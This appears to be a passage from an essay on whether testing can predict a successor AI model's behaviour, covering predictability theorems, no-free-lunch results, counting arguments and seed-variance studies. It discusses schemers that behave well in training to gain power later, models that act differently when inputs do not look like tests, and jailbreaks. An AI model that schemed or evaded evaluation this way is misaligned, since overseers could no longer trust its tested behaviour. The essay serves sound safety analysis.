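The simplest change is an intervention that fixes a variable *Z* at a value *z*, whatever it would otherwise have been. The agent's "preference gap" between two decisions is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second after the change, according to the agent's own world model. Observers don't know that model, but they can calculate the smallest gap under any world model consistent with the record. If this smallest gap is positive, the agent will not take the second decision. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if observers can exclude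 at least one decision this way, and strongly predictable if they can exclude all but one.

Their first theorem gives the exact condition. Let *Y* be the utility, between 0 and 1, and *c* the context in which the agent decides. Let P₁ and E₁ be the probabilities and averages that observers record when the agent takes decision 1, and P₀ and E₀ those for decision 0. Observers can exclude decision 0 in favor of decision 1 if and only if:

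[E₁(Y | c, z) × P₁(c, z)] / [P₁(c, z) + 1 − P₁(z)] − [E₀(Y | c, z) × P₀(c, z) + 1 − P₀(z)] / [P₀(c, z) + 1 − P₀(z)] > 0

The first fraction is the lowest average utility that decision 1 could have after the intervention, and the second is the highest that decision 0 could have. Observers have seen what happens when *Z* equals *z* only in cases where it took that value without the intervention. For the remaining cases, whose share is 1 − P(*z*), the formula uses the lowest possible utility for decision 1 and the highest possible utility for decision 0.

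Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Its utility is 1 if the outcome is good and 0 otherwise, and *Z* records the patient's blood pressure as 0 or 1. There are five equally common kinds of patient, but observers see only blood pressure, treatment and outcome. The question is what the AI will do for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes *Z* at 1. Two world models, here called A and B, give different answers:

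| Kind of patient | *Z* without the drug | Outcome without the drug (treatment 0 / 1) | Outcome with *Z* fixed at 1, model A (treatment 0 / 1) | Outcome with *Z* fixed at 1, model B (treatment 0 / 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Good outcomes | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

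Both world models fit all the recorded observations, and without the second drug both lead the AI to choose treatment 1. With the drug, an AI with model A still chooses treatment 1, but an AI with model B switches to treatment 0. The models differ only for patients of kinds 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has ever seen with a *Z* of 1.

The AI has no further context here, so both denominators in the formula equal 1. After the intervention, treatment 1 works for at least 40% of patients (kinds 1 and 4), while treatment 0 works for at most 80% (kind 4 and the three unseen kinds). The smallest possible gap in favor of treatment 1 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. In favor of treatment 0, it is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Neither number is positive, so observers can't exclude either treatment. The record still provides some information, since both numbers would be −1 without it.

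With a different record, the same formula does exclude a treatment. Suppose 90% of patients already had a *Z* of 1, and the share of all patients who both had a *Z* of 1 and did well was 80% under treatment 1 and 20% under treatment 0. After the intervention, treatment 1 would help at least 80% of patients, and treatment 0 would help at most 30%, even if it worked in every unseen case. An AI that meets the three assumptions would therefore not choose treatment 0, although nobody has watched it treat patients on the second drug. If treatment 0 were the dangerous one, this would be a safety guarantee about untested behavior. Bellot and colleagues also prove that watching the agent in several environments, with different variables fixed, can tighten the bounds.

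The guarantee depends on how much of the new situation observers have already seen. If *Z* never took the value *z*, then P(*z*) is zero and the smallest gap is −1, whatever else the record contains. The rule of three fails in the same way for a subgroup with no test cases. Bellot and colleagues prove a stronger negative result, that observers cannot exclude any decision when the agent learns that something about *Z* has changed but nobody has specified what. Many unanticipated situations are worse still, since a new tool or a new law may not correspond to any variable in the developer's records.

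Relaxing the assumptions weakens the conclusions observers can draw. If the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any set of outcomes), the bounds in the medical example loosen from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent settles for decisions that are only nearly the best, observers need a larger gap before they can exclude anything. Knowing the causes at work tightens the bounds.

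For value drift, the assumption that matters most is that observers know the agent's utility. A successor whose values have drifted pursues something else that happened to correlate with the recorded utility during testing. Bellot and colleagues also analyze this case. If outcomes that are good by the medical record are also good by the AI's private measure at least 90% of the time, the bounds become −0.64 and −0.82. If the two measures can differ without limit, both bounds fall to −1 and the record is useless. So to use these theorems against drift, a developer must first assume some limit on how far the successor's aims have moved.

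An agent's record can also narrow down some of its beliefs about its own conduct. Treatment 1 harms a patient if treatment 0 would have led to a better outcome. From the success rates of 60% and 40%, observers can infer that the medical AI believes treatment 1 harms between 0% and 40% of patients. In the table, it harms 20%, all of kind 3. Under one common definition, a decision is fair if the person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. The beliefs consistent with an agent's record always include perfect fairness in this sense, so no record of behavior could show that the AI believes its decisions are unfair.

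### Preferences and irrationality

Suppose the developer knew what the successor would do in every possible situation, tested or not. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) assumes the same complete knowledge of behavior, although the agents it considers are people. It divides an agent into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into actions and includes all of the agent's mistakes and biases. The agent's policy is the complete list of what it does in each situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if the planner produces that policy when given that reward function.

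Every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the policy in question. If the successor always refuses to help with theft, it may object to theft and plan well, it may want theft to succeed but reliably do the opposite of what would serve that aim, or it may want nothing and refuse out of habit. More observation can't show which explanation is right, since the argument already assumes that the developer knows the whole policy.

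It is natural to reply that the simplest explanation is the likeliest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, and argue as follows:

1. Any compatible pair of planner and reward function yields the policy, once one runs the planner. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few short instructions turn the policy into a "degenerate" pair. One such pair is a reward of zero for everything with a planner that always produces the policy. Another rewards the agent for doing whatever the policy does, with a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward.
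3. So these degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.
4. Two minus signs turn any compatible pair into another one, with the opposite reward function and a planner that pursues the opposite of what it is given. This adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish what an agent wants from the exact opposite. The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer is a single character and every other answer is enormously long. The paper excludes such languages as unreasonable but acknowledges that nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable one. It also conjectures that the pair most people would accept for a human being is far more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. The result about opposite rewards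 doesn't depend on this conjecture.

This ambiguity matters when one model replaces another. If the model never changed and the developer knew its whole policy, the developer could look up what it would do without needing to know why. But suppose a successor keeps the predecessor's reward function and plans better. If the predecessor refused to help a thief because it objected to theft, the successor will refuse too. If the predecessor wanted the theft to succeed and refused only because its planning worked against its own goals, the successor will help. Both explanations fit the predecessor's behavior. Few people would take the second seriously, but they need assumptions beyond the behavior to rule it out.

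People constantly judge each other's preferences and lapses, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Stronger assumptions can let an observer infer more from behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann's paper reports earlier work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh on agents that always act optimally. An observer who watches such an agent in every possible kind of environment can recover its reward function, up to harmless changes such as doubling all rewards. Bellot and colleagues also assume a competent agent, and they let observers see its utility. These assumptions let them rule out some actions, while Armstrong and Mindermann can't rule out any reward.

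### Certificates and their costs

A developer might try to certify a successor model's conduct without determining its aims. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that a procedure that examines a model and labels it "aligned" or "unaligned" can have any two of three desirable properties, soundness, completeness and tractability, but never all three. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned model. A complete procedure never rejects a model that is aligned over the full range of inputs. A tractable procedure has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

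A procedure that always answers "aligned" is complete and fast but worthless. One that certifies a model only over a limited region of inputs can be sound and fast, but it does not certify the model over the full range. One that checks every case exactly can be sound and complete for small networks, but its running time may grow exponentially.

Two separate arguments rule out having all three, and the first concerns computation. Deciding whether a network satisfies even a simple condition on every input is NP-hard. No known method solves all such problems without taking impractically long as the network grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For systems that can carry out any computation, the problem is undecidable, so no method solves every case even with unlimited time. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not such systems, because they have a fixed maximum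 input and finite precision.

The other argument is that tests may not provide enough evidence to tell an aligned model from a misaligned one. Agarwal illustrates it with a model that takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers 1 if the number is above its threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The model counts as aligned if it answers 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. A model with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 isn't, but their answers differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. If no test falls in that interval, the procedure must certify both models, which is unsound, or reject both, which is incomplete. For more complicated models, Agarwal assumes that any finite set of tests fails to distinguish some such pair, so this argument, too, assumes something close to its conclusion.

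It also assumes that a fast procedure has access only to a model's outputs. Anyone who could read the two thresholds would know which model was aligned. The argument from evidence therefore applies to procedures that sample outputs, and only the argument from computation applies to those that calculate from the weights.

### Worst cases and particular models

Agarwal's trilemma is a worst-case result. Every procedure fails on some model in a very large class, but the successor may not be one of those models. Similarly, an NP-hard problem can be easy in most cases that arise in practice. Agarwal trained a small network with 32 hidden units to keep its output above 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs. A fast and sound method certified up to 49% of that region, but its results were inconclusive beyond 64%. Since the network was correct on only 95% of the grid points used to check it, some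 of that failure may reflect real errors.

Srivastava's bounds are worst-case too. One of them covers a tester who chooses each prompt based on the earlier answers. If the inputs on which a dangerous model misbehaves are scattered as if at random, choosing prompts this way doesn't help, because each new prompt has the same small chance ε of hitting one. Srivastava leaves open whether such a tester can do better against particular kinds of model. The tester probably can, since real failures often come in clusters. A successor that covers up fraud by its operator in one setting will probably do something odd in similar settings, and a tester who notices can try more prompts like those.

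The bounds of Bellot and colleagues are worst-case in a narrower sense, because they allow for the least favorable world model that fits one particular agent's record. Learning more about the agent's beliefs could exclude that world model and improve the bound. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds for every policy, so no choice of agent avoids it. Likewise, tests on which both hypotheses predict agreement will never change the 5 to 1 odds in the Bayesian example, whichever two models the developer compares.

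Testers can learn much more from a model's behavior when they know what kind of system it is, as Agarwal's threshold models show. A single test at 0.05 distinguishes aligned from misaligned models unless the threshold is exactly 0.05. If two of these models both answer 0 at 0.30 and 1 at 0.31, both thresholds lie between those numbers, so the models must agree on at least 99% of all inputs, nearly all of them untested. Two matching answers are enough because threshold models differ only in their thresholds. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody has yet described the functions that training produces precisely enough to draw a similar conclusion from 10,000 matching answers.

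## No-free-lunch theorems and the counting of possible functions

Two matching answers were enough to compare the threshold models because those models form such a small family. If a model could instead be any function at all, its answers on some inputs would give no information about its answers on the rest. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved results of this kind in the 1990s, most influentially in 1996, and they became known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert took them to show that all learning algorithms perform equally well, on average, on cases outside their training data.

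Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days, there are eight possible histories. Any prediction rule gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in three, and no days right in one. So across all eight histories, expecting tomorrow to be like today does no better than expecting the opposite.

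### A theorem proved by counting

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version that needs only counting. If a function has *n* possible inputs and *k* possible outputs, and we have observed its output on *m* of the inputs, then exactly *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations. At any unobserved input, the same number of those functions, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹, give each possible output.

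We can prove this by writing the function as a list of *n* outputs, one for each input. The observations fix *m* entries in the list. Each of the other *n* − *m* entries can take any of *k* values, so there are *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ ways to complete the list. If we also fix one unobserved entry, *n* − *m* − 1 entries remain free, which leaves *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ completions whichever value we choose for that entry.

In their example, the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, so *n* and *k* are both 19. Someone observes that the function gives 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. 19¹⁶ functions, or about 288 quintillion, fit these observations. About 15 quintillion of them give 0 for an input of 0, the same number give 1, and so on up to 18.

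Most people would guess *f*(*x*) = *x*. But the remainder after dividing the cubic *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) by 19 also fits, because the product is zero at all three observed inputs. For an input of 0, the product is −352, which leaves a remainder of 9, so the cubic gives 9 where *f*(*x*) = *x* gives 0.

The cubic looks contrived, but it is hard to say why without relying on a preference that doesn't come from the data. One possible reason is that the straight line belongs to a smaller family. This arithmetic has only 361 straight lines *ax* + *b*, compared with 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. Statistical learning theory shows that if a small family is fixed in advance, a member's record on a large enough random sample is probably close to its record on further cases. But as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, the cubic also belongs to a family of 361, the functions *x*³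 − 4*x*² + *ax* + *b*. The theory gives a reason to prefer small families but no reason to prefer one of these two over the other, just as the emeralds gave no reason to prefer "green" to "grue".

### Why past success does not supply a bias

The past success of straight lines supports using them again only for someone who already assumes that new problems resemble old ones, which is itself an inductive bias. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by applying the theorem one level up, treating each learning problem as an input and the entire function that solves it as the output. After someone has seen the solutions to some of the problems, the possible sequences of solutions are still divided equally among all the functions that could solve the next one.

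Evolution seems to be a counterexample, since living things presumably began without knowledge and now learn very well. The paper tests this with an imaginary, infinitely large population of creatures, each of which computes some function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day brings one number, and a creature survives only if its function returns that same number. The first three days bring 4, 8 and 11. If every function was equally common at the start and the fourth day brings a new number, only one in 19 of the remaining creatures survives it, the same share as on the first day, so selection has taught the population nothing about new numbers. More would survive if creatures that computed simple functions such as *f*(*x*) = *x* were more common at the start. Selection can therefore improve survival on new numbers only if the starting population is already biased toward some functions.

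### The network's induction and the evaluator's

Training and then testing a model involves two separate inductions. Training uses examples to produce a set of weights, which fix what the network does on every other input. The evaluator then uses the trained network's test outputs to infer what it would output elsewhere. The theorem applies to both inductions, with different consequences.

The counting argument implies that a network's training examples cannot by themselves determine its behavior on other inputs. That behavior must also depend on the network's inductive bias, which comes from such things as its architecture, starting weights and training algorithm. Networks can still generalize well, but the examples alone don't explain why.

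The theorem implies that an evaluator cannot tell from test results alone which function the network has learned, even if it learned exactly what the developer intended. If a successor has matched its predecessor on every tested number, only one in 19 of the functions that fit those results also gives the predecessor's output on a given untested number.

One of these inductions can fail while the other succeeds. Suppose a developer wants *f*(*x*) = *x* and trains a network on 4, 8 and 11, but the network learns the cubic. An evaluator who tests the same three numbers and knows nothing else will probably be fooled. But if the evaluator knows that this kind of network always learns a polynomial of degree three or less, the three tests leave only 19 candidates, one for each possible output at 0. A fourth test, at 0, gives 9 and identifies the cubic. The evaluator can then predict all 19 outputs,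 including the ones the developer didn't want. Two networks of this kind that agree on any four numbers must agree on all 19.

So an evaluator who knows the network's inductive bias can use it to fill the gaps left by the tests. Knowing that networks usually generalize well is not enough, because that usually means they do well on new inputs from the population that supplied their training data. A *C*-honest model would also do well on those inputs if condition *C* never held in that population.

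The theorem is compatible with the rule of three, which gave an upper bound on drift without assuming anything about the functions. The rule describes how rarely a procedure errs over repeated random samples, and doesn't assign a probability to any function. If someone picked the successor at random from all functions with 19 possible outputs, it would match its predecessor on 10,000 different prompts with a probability of 19⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A person who saw those matches and still held that every function was equally likely would have to call them a coincidence, and would expect the next prompt to match only one time in 19. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that Rao and colleagues made a similar criticism in 1995, arguing that treating every function as equally likely means assuming a random universe "in which learning is impossible".

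### Arvan's argument

Marcus Arvan draws a much stronger conclusion from the number of possible functions. Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, summarizes an argument that he had made at greater length in the journal *AI & Society*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People can put a language model in a practically unlimited number of situations, so it could have learned any of a practically unlimited number of functions.
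2. Whatever evidence researchers collect, from tests or from inside the network, covers a tiny part of those situations.
3. For every aligned function that fits the evidence, vastly more misaligned functions fit it equally well. His example is a model that tells people the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lies.
4. So misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, however much evidence researchers have.

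He concludes that safety testing offers only an illusion of progress. He thinks people can get adequately aligned behavior from AI only the way they get it from each other, through policing, military force, and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad conduct.

The date in his example has passed without any model gaining such power, but a later date would work just as well. Premises 1 and 3 are hard to dispute if they are about which functions are possible. The weak step is the last one, which infers how probable the functions are from how many there are.

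Infinitely many hypotheses can share a small probability. Suppose someone gives a probability of 1/2 to "this model is always honest", 1/4 to "it starts lying on day 1", 1/8 to "it starts lying on day 2", and so on. The infinitely many dishonest hypotheses are together only as probable as the single honest one. If the model is honest for ten days, that rules out the first ten dishonest hypotheses and raises the probability that it is always honest to 99.9%. Nothing shows that these starting probabilities are right, but they are consistent and fit the evidence, so step 4 doesn't follow from the premises.

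The rise to 99.9% happened only because some hypotheses predicted lies that did not occur. As with the hidden difference in the Bayesian example, ten honest days would not change the odds between a model that is always honest and one that lies only once it gains power. Arvan is therefore right that more tests of the same kind do not help against such a model, but he is wrong that the number of such models makes one of them the most likely.

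Step 4 would follow if every function that fits the data were equally probable. But then a trained language model would almost certainly answer new prompts with random symbols, since nearly all of those functions do. Real models write grammatical and mostly relevant answers to prompts that nobody has written before, so some of the functions that fit must be more probable than others.

"Equally probable" also has no fixed meaning until someone specifies what to count. In 1889, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle.

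One could count a neural network's possible functions, weight settings or goals. Training starts from random weights, and a great many weight settings can compute the same function. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in wide networks, a disproportionately large share of the possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Picking weights at random would therefore produce some functions much more often than others.

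### Counting schemers

A more careful counting argument concerns goals. In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith asks how likely training is to produce a "schemer", a model that behaves well during training as a means of gaining power later. Suppose that training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. The argument is then:

1. To score well without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal, such as gold coins, something that goes along with them very closely, or the reward itself.
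2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because power would help with nearly all of them and scoring well now is a way to get it.
3. So, in a sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers score well in training.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the "strict counting argument" and doubts its last step, which treats training as if it picked at random among the models that score well. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we can infer little about where he ate dinner without knowing which food he prefers. Similarly, most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but people routinely build working cars.

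He also shows how quickly selection can overcome a large imbalance in the number of possible goals. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each training step can halve the remaining possibilities, 100 additional steps would be enough to cancel that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. The ratio is made up, and the additional steps will remove schemers only if something in training favors non-schemers.

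Carlsmith relies instead on a weaker version, which he calls the "hazy counting argument". He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and that nobody has a good account of which models training favors, so the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. He admits that this is "unprincipled and informal", but he thinks the number of goals still matters. A model could also behave well in training because it wanted the laboratory's staff to get raises, but nobody would give that possibility much weight merely because they couldn't exclude it.

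Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They applied the same reasoning to overfitting, in which a network fits its training data but fails on new data. Far more functions fit the training data and behave arbitrarily elsewhere than fit it and generalize, so by this reasoning networks should fail on new data. Since they regularly succeed, Belrose and Pope concluded that the reasoning is unsound.

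Their reply defeats the strict argument, whose last step Carlsmith had already questioned. It is less effective against the hazy one. We have watched networks succeed on new data, which is how we know they don't usually overfit. But a schemer would succeed on that data too, so this success can't refute the argument about scheming. We need other evidence that training disfavors schemers, such as knowledge of how training shapes goals.

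The developer in the Bayesian example also can't count possible functions or goals to decide whether the starting probability of a hidden difference should be 10% or 0.1%. At most, the variety of ways a hidden difference could arise is a reason not to set that probability at zero.

### Replies to the theorems

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept only a weaker lesson than Wolpert's, that any algorithm that uses nothing but data does badly on some problem where another algorithm does well. But they point out that many standard methods also require a set of hypotheses that the user is willing to consider, and that such a method can be justified relative to that set. If the set is suitably limited and contains a good hypothesis, then with enough data, choosing the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the data will probably give a result close to the best available. Choosing the one with the most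 errors has no such guarantee, so the two methods are not equivalent.

The evaluator who knew that the network had learned a polynomial of degree three or less reasoned this way. A developer comparing two language models could do the same by stating which functions their training might have produced and defending that claim with facts about the training. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that every such claim needs its own support, so this reasoning faces the same regress as Norton's theory. But researchers can at least investigate a specific claim about one kind of network.

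Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, dispute the assumption that all functions are equally likely. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Almost all possible strings of data are incompressible. For example, at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. Real data are usually far more compressible, and the paper argues that neural networks are also biased toward compressible data.

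In one experiment, researchers generated number sequences from formulas built with addition, multiplication and whole-number division. The formula (2 + *i*) × *i*, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that the language model GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer, and the bias toward simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model. Because GPT-3 could have learned this bias from its training text, the researchers also generated ten-digit sequences of zeros and ones from untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights. Repetitive sequences, such as all zeros, were again exponentially more likely than complex ones.

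This is direct evidence that networks have a bias before they see any data, as the theorem requires of any learner. Networks can still learn complex functions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a set of images with random ones. Standard networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, yet the same networks did well on new images when trained on the true labels. So networks can learn arbitrary exceptions when fitting the data requires it, and their preference for simplicity matters only where more than one function fits the data.

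It is less clear why simpler functions should be more accurate. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the established theorems connect good generalization to small families of functions, and they know of none that connects it to the simplicity of a single function. How simple a function is also depends on the language used to describe it, as with "grue". Sterkenburg and colleagues also cite Teney and colleagues, who found a simplicity bias unhelpful for some tasks. Networks of a common type were close to the best possible for classifying images but poorly suited to learning from tables of data.

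Ebtekar and colleagues agree with Goldblum and colleagues that real data and networks share a simple structure, but ask what that structure is simple relative to. They add that, according to their result on learning from earlier problems, an argument from the past success of networks also needs a bias. They propose favoring hypotheses that are accessible to the learner over ones that are simple in an absolute sense. Information is more accessible to a learner who can reach it with shorter directions. For someone with no resources, the shortest way to specify *Hamlet* may be close to its full text, while someone with an internet connection needs only a one-line command to download it.

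The formal version of the proposal builds on Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff induction treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the data. It gives a program of *L* bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight, and then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Ebtekar and colleagues also let the programs read everything the learner already has, such as stored files or the internet. They prove that, up to a fixed constant, another predictor can outperform this method only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the learner lacked. They also prove that no short program can create such information.

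No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because that would require knowing which programs ever produce an output. More importantly for a developer, the method is guaranteed only to do about as well overall as any realistic method of prediction, so its predictions can still be wrong. The guarantee also applies to the total loss over a whole sequence of predictions. If a model answers honestly 10,000 times and then lies when an unforeseen condition arises, the method may fail to predict the lie and still lose only a few dozen bits in total. That is a small loss in this theory, even though the lie could be the behavior the developer most needed to predict.

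### What a preference for simplicity buys

Suppose training favors functions by Solomonoff's rule. If "honest except when *C*" takes *b* more bits to specify than "honest", it starts out 2ᵇ times less likely. The altered copy of the predecessor reverses its answers at one 40-digit number, and specifying that number alone takes about 133 bits, so the odds against that exception are at least 10⁴⁰ to 1. The odds against *some* exception of this type are much lower, because there are about 10⁴⁰ such numbers, but almost none of these exceptions would affect any given prompt. A developer who accepts this preference for simplicity can stop worrying about arbitrary exceptions like these.

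An exception takes far fewer bits to specify if it uses concepts the network already has. A model that can already tell when an input looks like a test, as GPT-5.2 could in OpenAI's replay experiment, might need only a small addition to behave differently when an input doesn't look like one. If that addition took ten bits, the odds against it would be about 1,000 to 1, and if it took five, they would be 32 to 1. These bit counts are only illustrations, because nobody can reliably measure them in a large network. But a condition that is easy to describe often also comes up in real use.

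Goldblum and colleagues explain why networks generalize with a formula that limits how far a function's error rate in a whole population can exceed its error rate on *n* random examples. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the difference is no more than √[(*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*], where *K* is the function's length in bits. For a function of 1,000 bits, 10,000 examples and a δ of 0.05, the limit is 18.7 percentage points. Adding an exception of 20 bits raises it only to 18.8, so the honest function and the one with the exception have almost the same guarantee. Both guarantees can be true because they cover only the population that supplied the examples, and if *C* never holds there, the exception causes no errors.

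A preference for simplicity may even favor the wrong function. "Gives answers that reviewers approve of" might be easier for a network to represent than "honest", and it would fit the training data better wherever reviewers make mistakes. Carlsmith describes a similar argument that a model that pursues exactly what training rewards may need a complicated goal, while a schemer can score equally well with a simpler one. If training favors simple goals, this would make schemers more likely. He also thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires may slow a model down, in which case training might favor models that don't scheme.

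To rule out drift, a developer only needs the shared bias to lead both models to the same function, even if it doesn't favor honesty. That is more likely when one function is much simpler than every other that fits the training data. If two functions differ in complexity by only a few bits, a small change in the data or the starting weights might determine which one the successor learns.

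## Evidence from shared training

Ten thousand matching answers left the odds of sameness against a hidden difference at 5 to 1, exactly where they began. Knowing how the developer made the two models can change those odds. The argument appeals to common causes:

1. What a model does in any situation, tested or not, depends on its weights.
2. Training produced those weights.
3. The predecessor and the successor had the same training, or nearly the same.
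4. Similar causes usually have similar effects.
5. So the two models probably also behave alike in situations that no test covered.

People reason this way when they buy a glass without dropping it first, because they know how others from the same production line break. The argument is still an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, but the cases are now training runs instead of prompts. Researchers can repeat a training run with one change and measure how much the resulting models differ. This lets them check how much training two models share, and whether small differences in training lead to only small differences between the models.

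### Three degrees of sharing

Two models have the most in common when they share a base model. The developer either post-trains separate copies of one pre-trained network or trains the predecessor a little further. Either way, the two models start with identical weights, which encode everything the network learned in pre-training.

Two models can also share a recipe but not a base model. The developer reuses the architecture, data and procedure but repeats pre-training from the beginning, usually with a different random seed. The seed is a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

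Finally, the two training recipes may be similar but not identical. The developer might keep the architecture and the post-training but collect or filter the pre-training data differently. Most successors trained from scratch are probably in this category, because a company that pays for a new pre-training run usually wants a better model.

### Recipes that leave behavior open

Repeating a training procedure produces the same behavior only if the procedure determines that behavior. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that perform equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. Nothing in the procedure favors one of these models over the others, so arbitrary details such as the seed determine which one the developer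 gets.

Underspecified training produces models that make different mistakes, while misleading data, the more familiar problem, should lead models to make the same one. For example, if a skin-cancer classifier relies on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots, every classifier trained on those pictures should do the same.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Accuracy on the ordinary images also poorly predicted which classifiers would be most accurate on the altered ones.

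Classifiers that shared a base disagreed less often, but they still disagreed. The researchers made another 30 classifiers from one pre-trained network. On average, two of these disagreed on 6.4% of ordinary test images and 25.3% of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. For the classifiers trained separately from scratch, the figures were 16.0% and 50.9%. The two groups also differed in size and in the amount of training data, so the shared base may not explain the whole gap.

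A medical example is closer to the developer's problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, starting from the same base and changing only the random starting weights for the final stage. When they compared two of the models closely, the probabilities the models gave were about equally reliable on pictures from the four types of camera used in training, but not on pictures from a fifth type. Comparing the models only on the first four types would not have revealed this difference.

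Language models can diverge even further. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, a difference that the standard test had not revealed even though all the copies started from the same base model.

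BERT is small and old by current standards, and larger models may be more consistent. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights), with five seeds for each size. It measured how much the models' probabilities for the next word or word fragment differed. The models became more similar early in training, when they mostly reproduced how common each word is, and then diverged as they began to use context. Later the larger models slowly became more similar again, while the smallest hardly did.

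Models trained from different seeds agreed well on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they disagreed more after training than before it, even though every model had steadily improved at prediction. Rare words are not the same as rare situations, but the result fits the idea that a training recipe determines behavior only where there is a lot of data. Data is more likely to be sparse for situations nobody anticipated.

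### Refusals in 150 models

None of those models had learned to refuse harmful requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied models that had. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The researchers started from 25 pre-training recipes, which differed in where the text came from and how it was filtered. For each recipe, they took three base models of one billion parameters, pre-trained with different seeds. They then gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models in total.

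Each model answered each of 3,212 prompts 20 times. Another AI model judged whether each answer was a refusal, which gave every model a non-refusal rate for every prompt. To compare two models, the researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between the models' rates. The correlation is 1 if plotting one model's rates against the other's gives a rising straight line, and 0 if the rates have no linear relationship.

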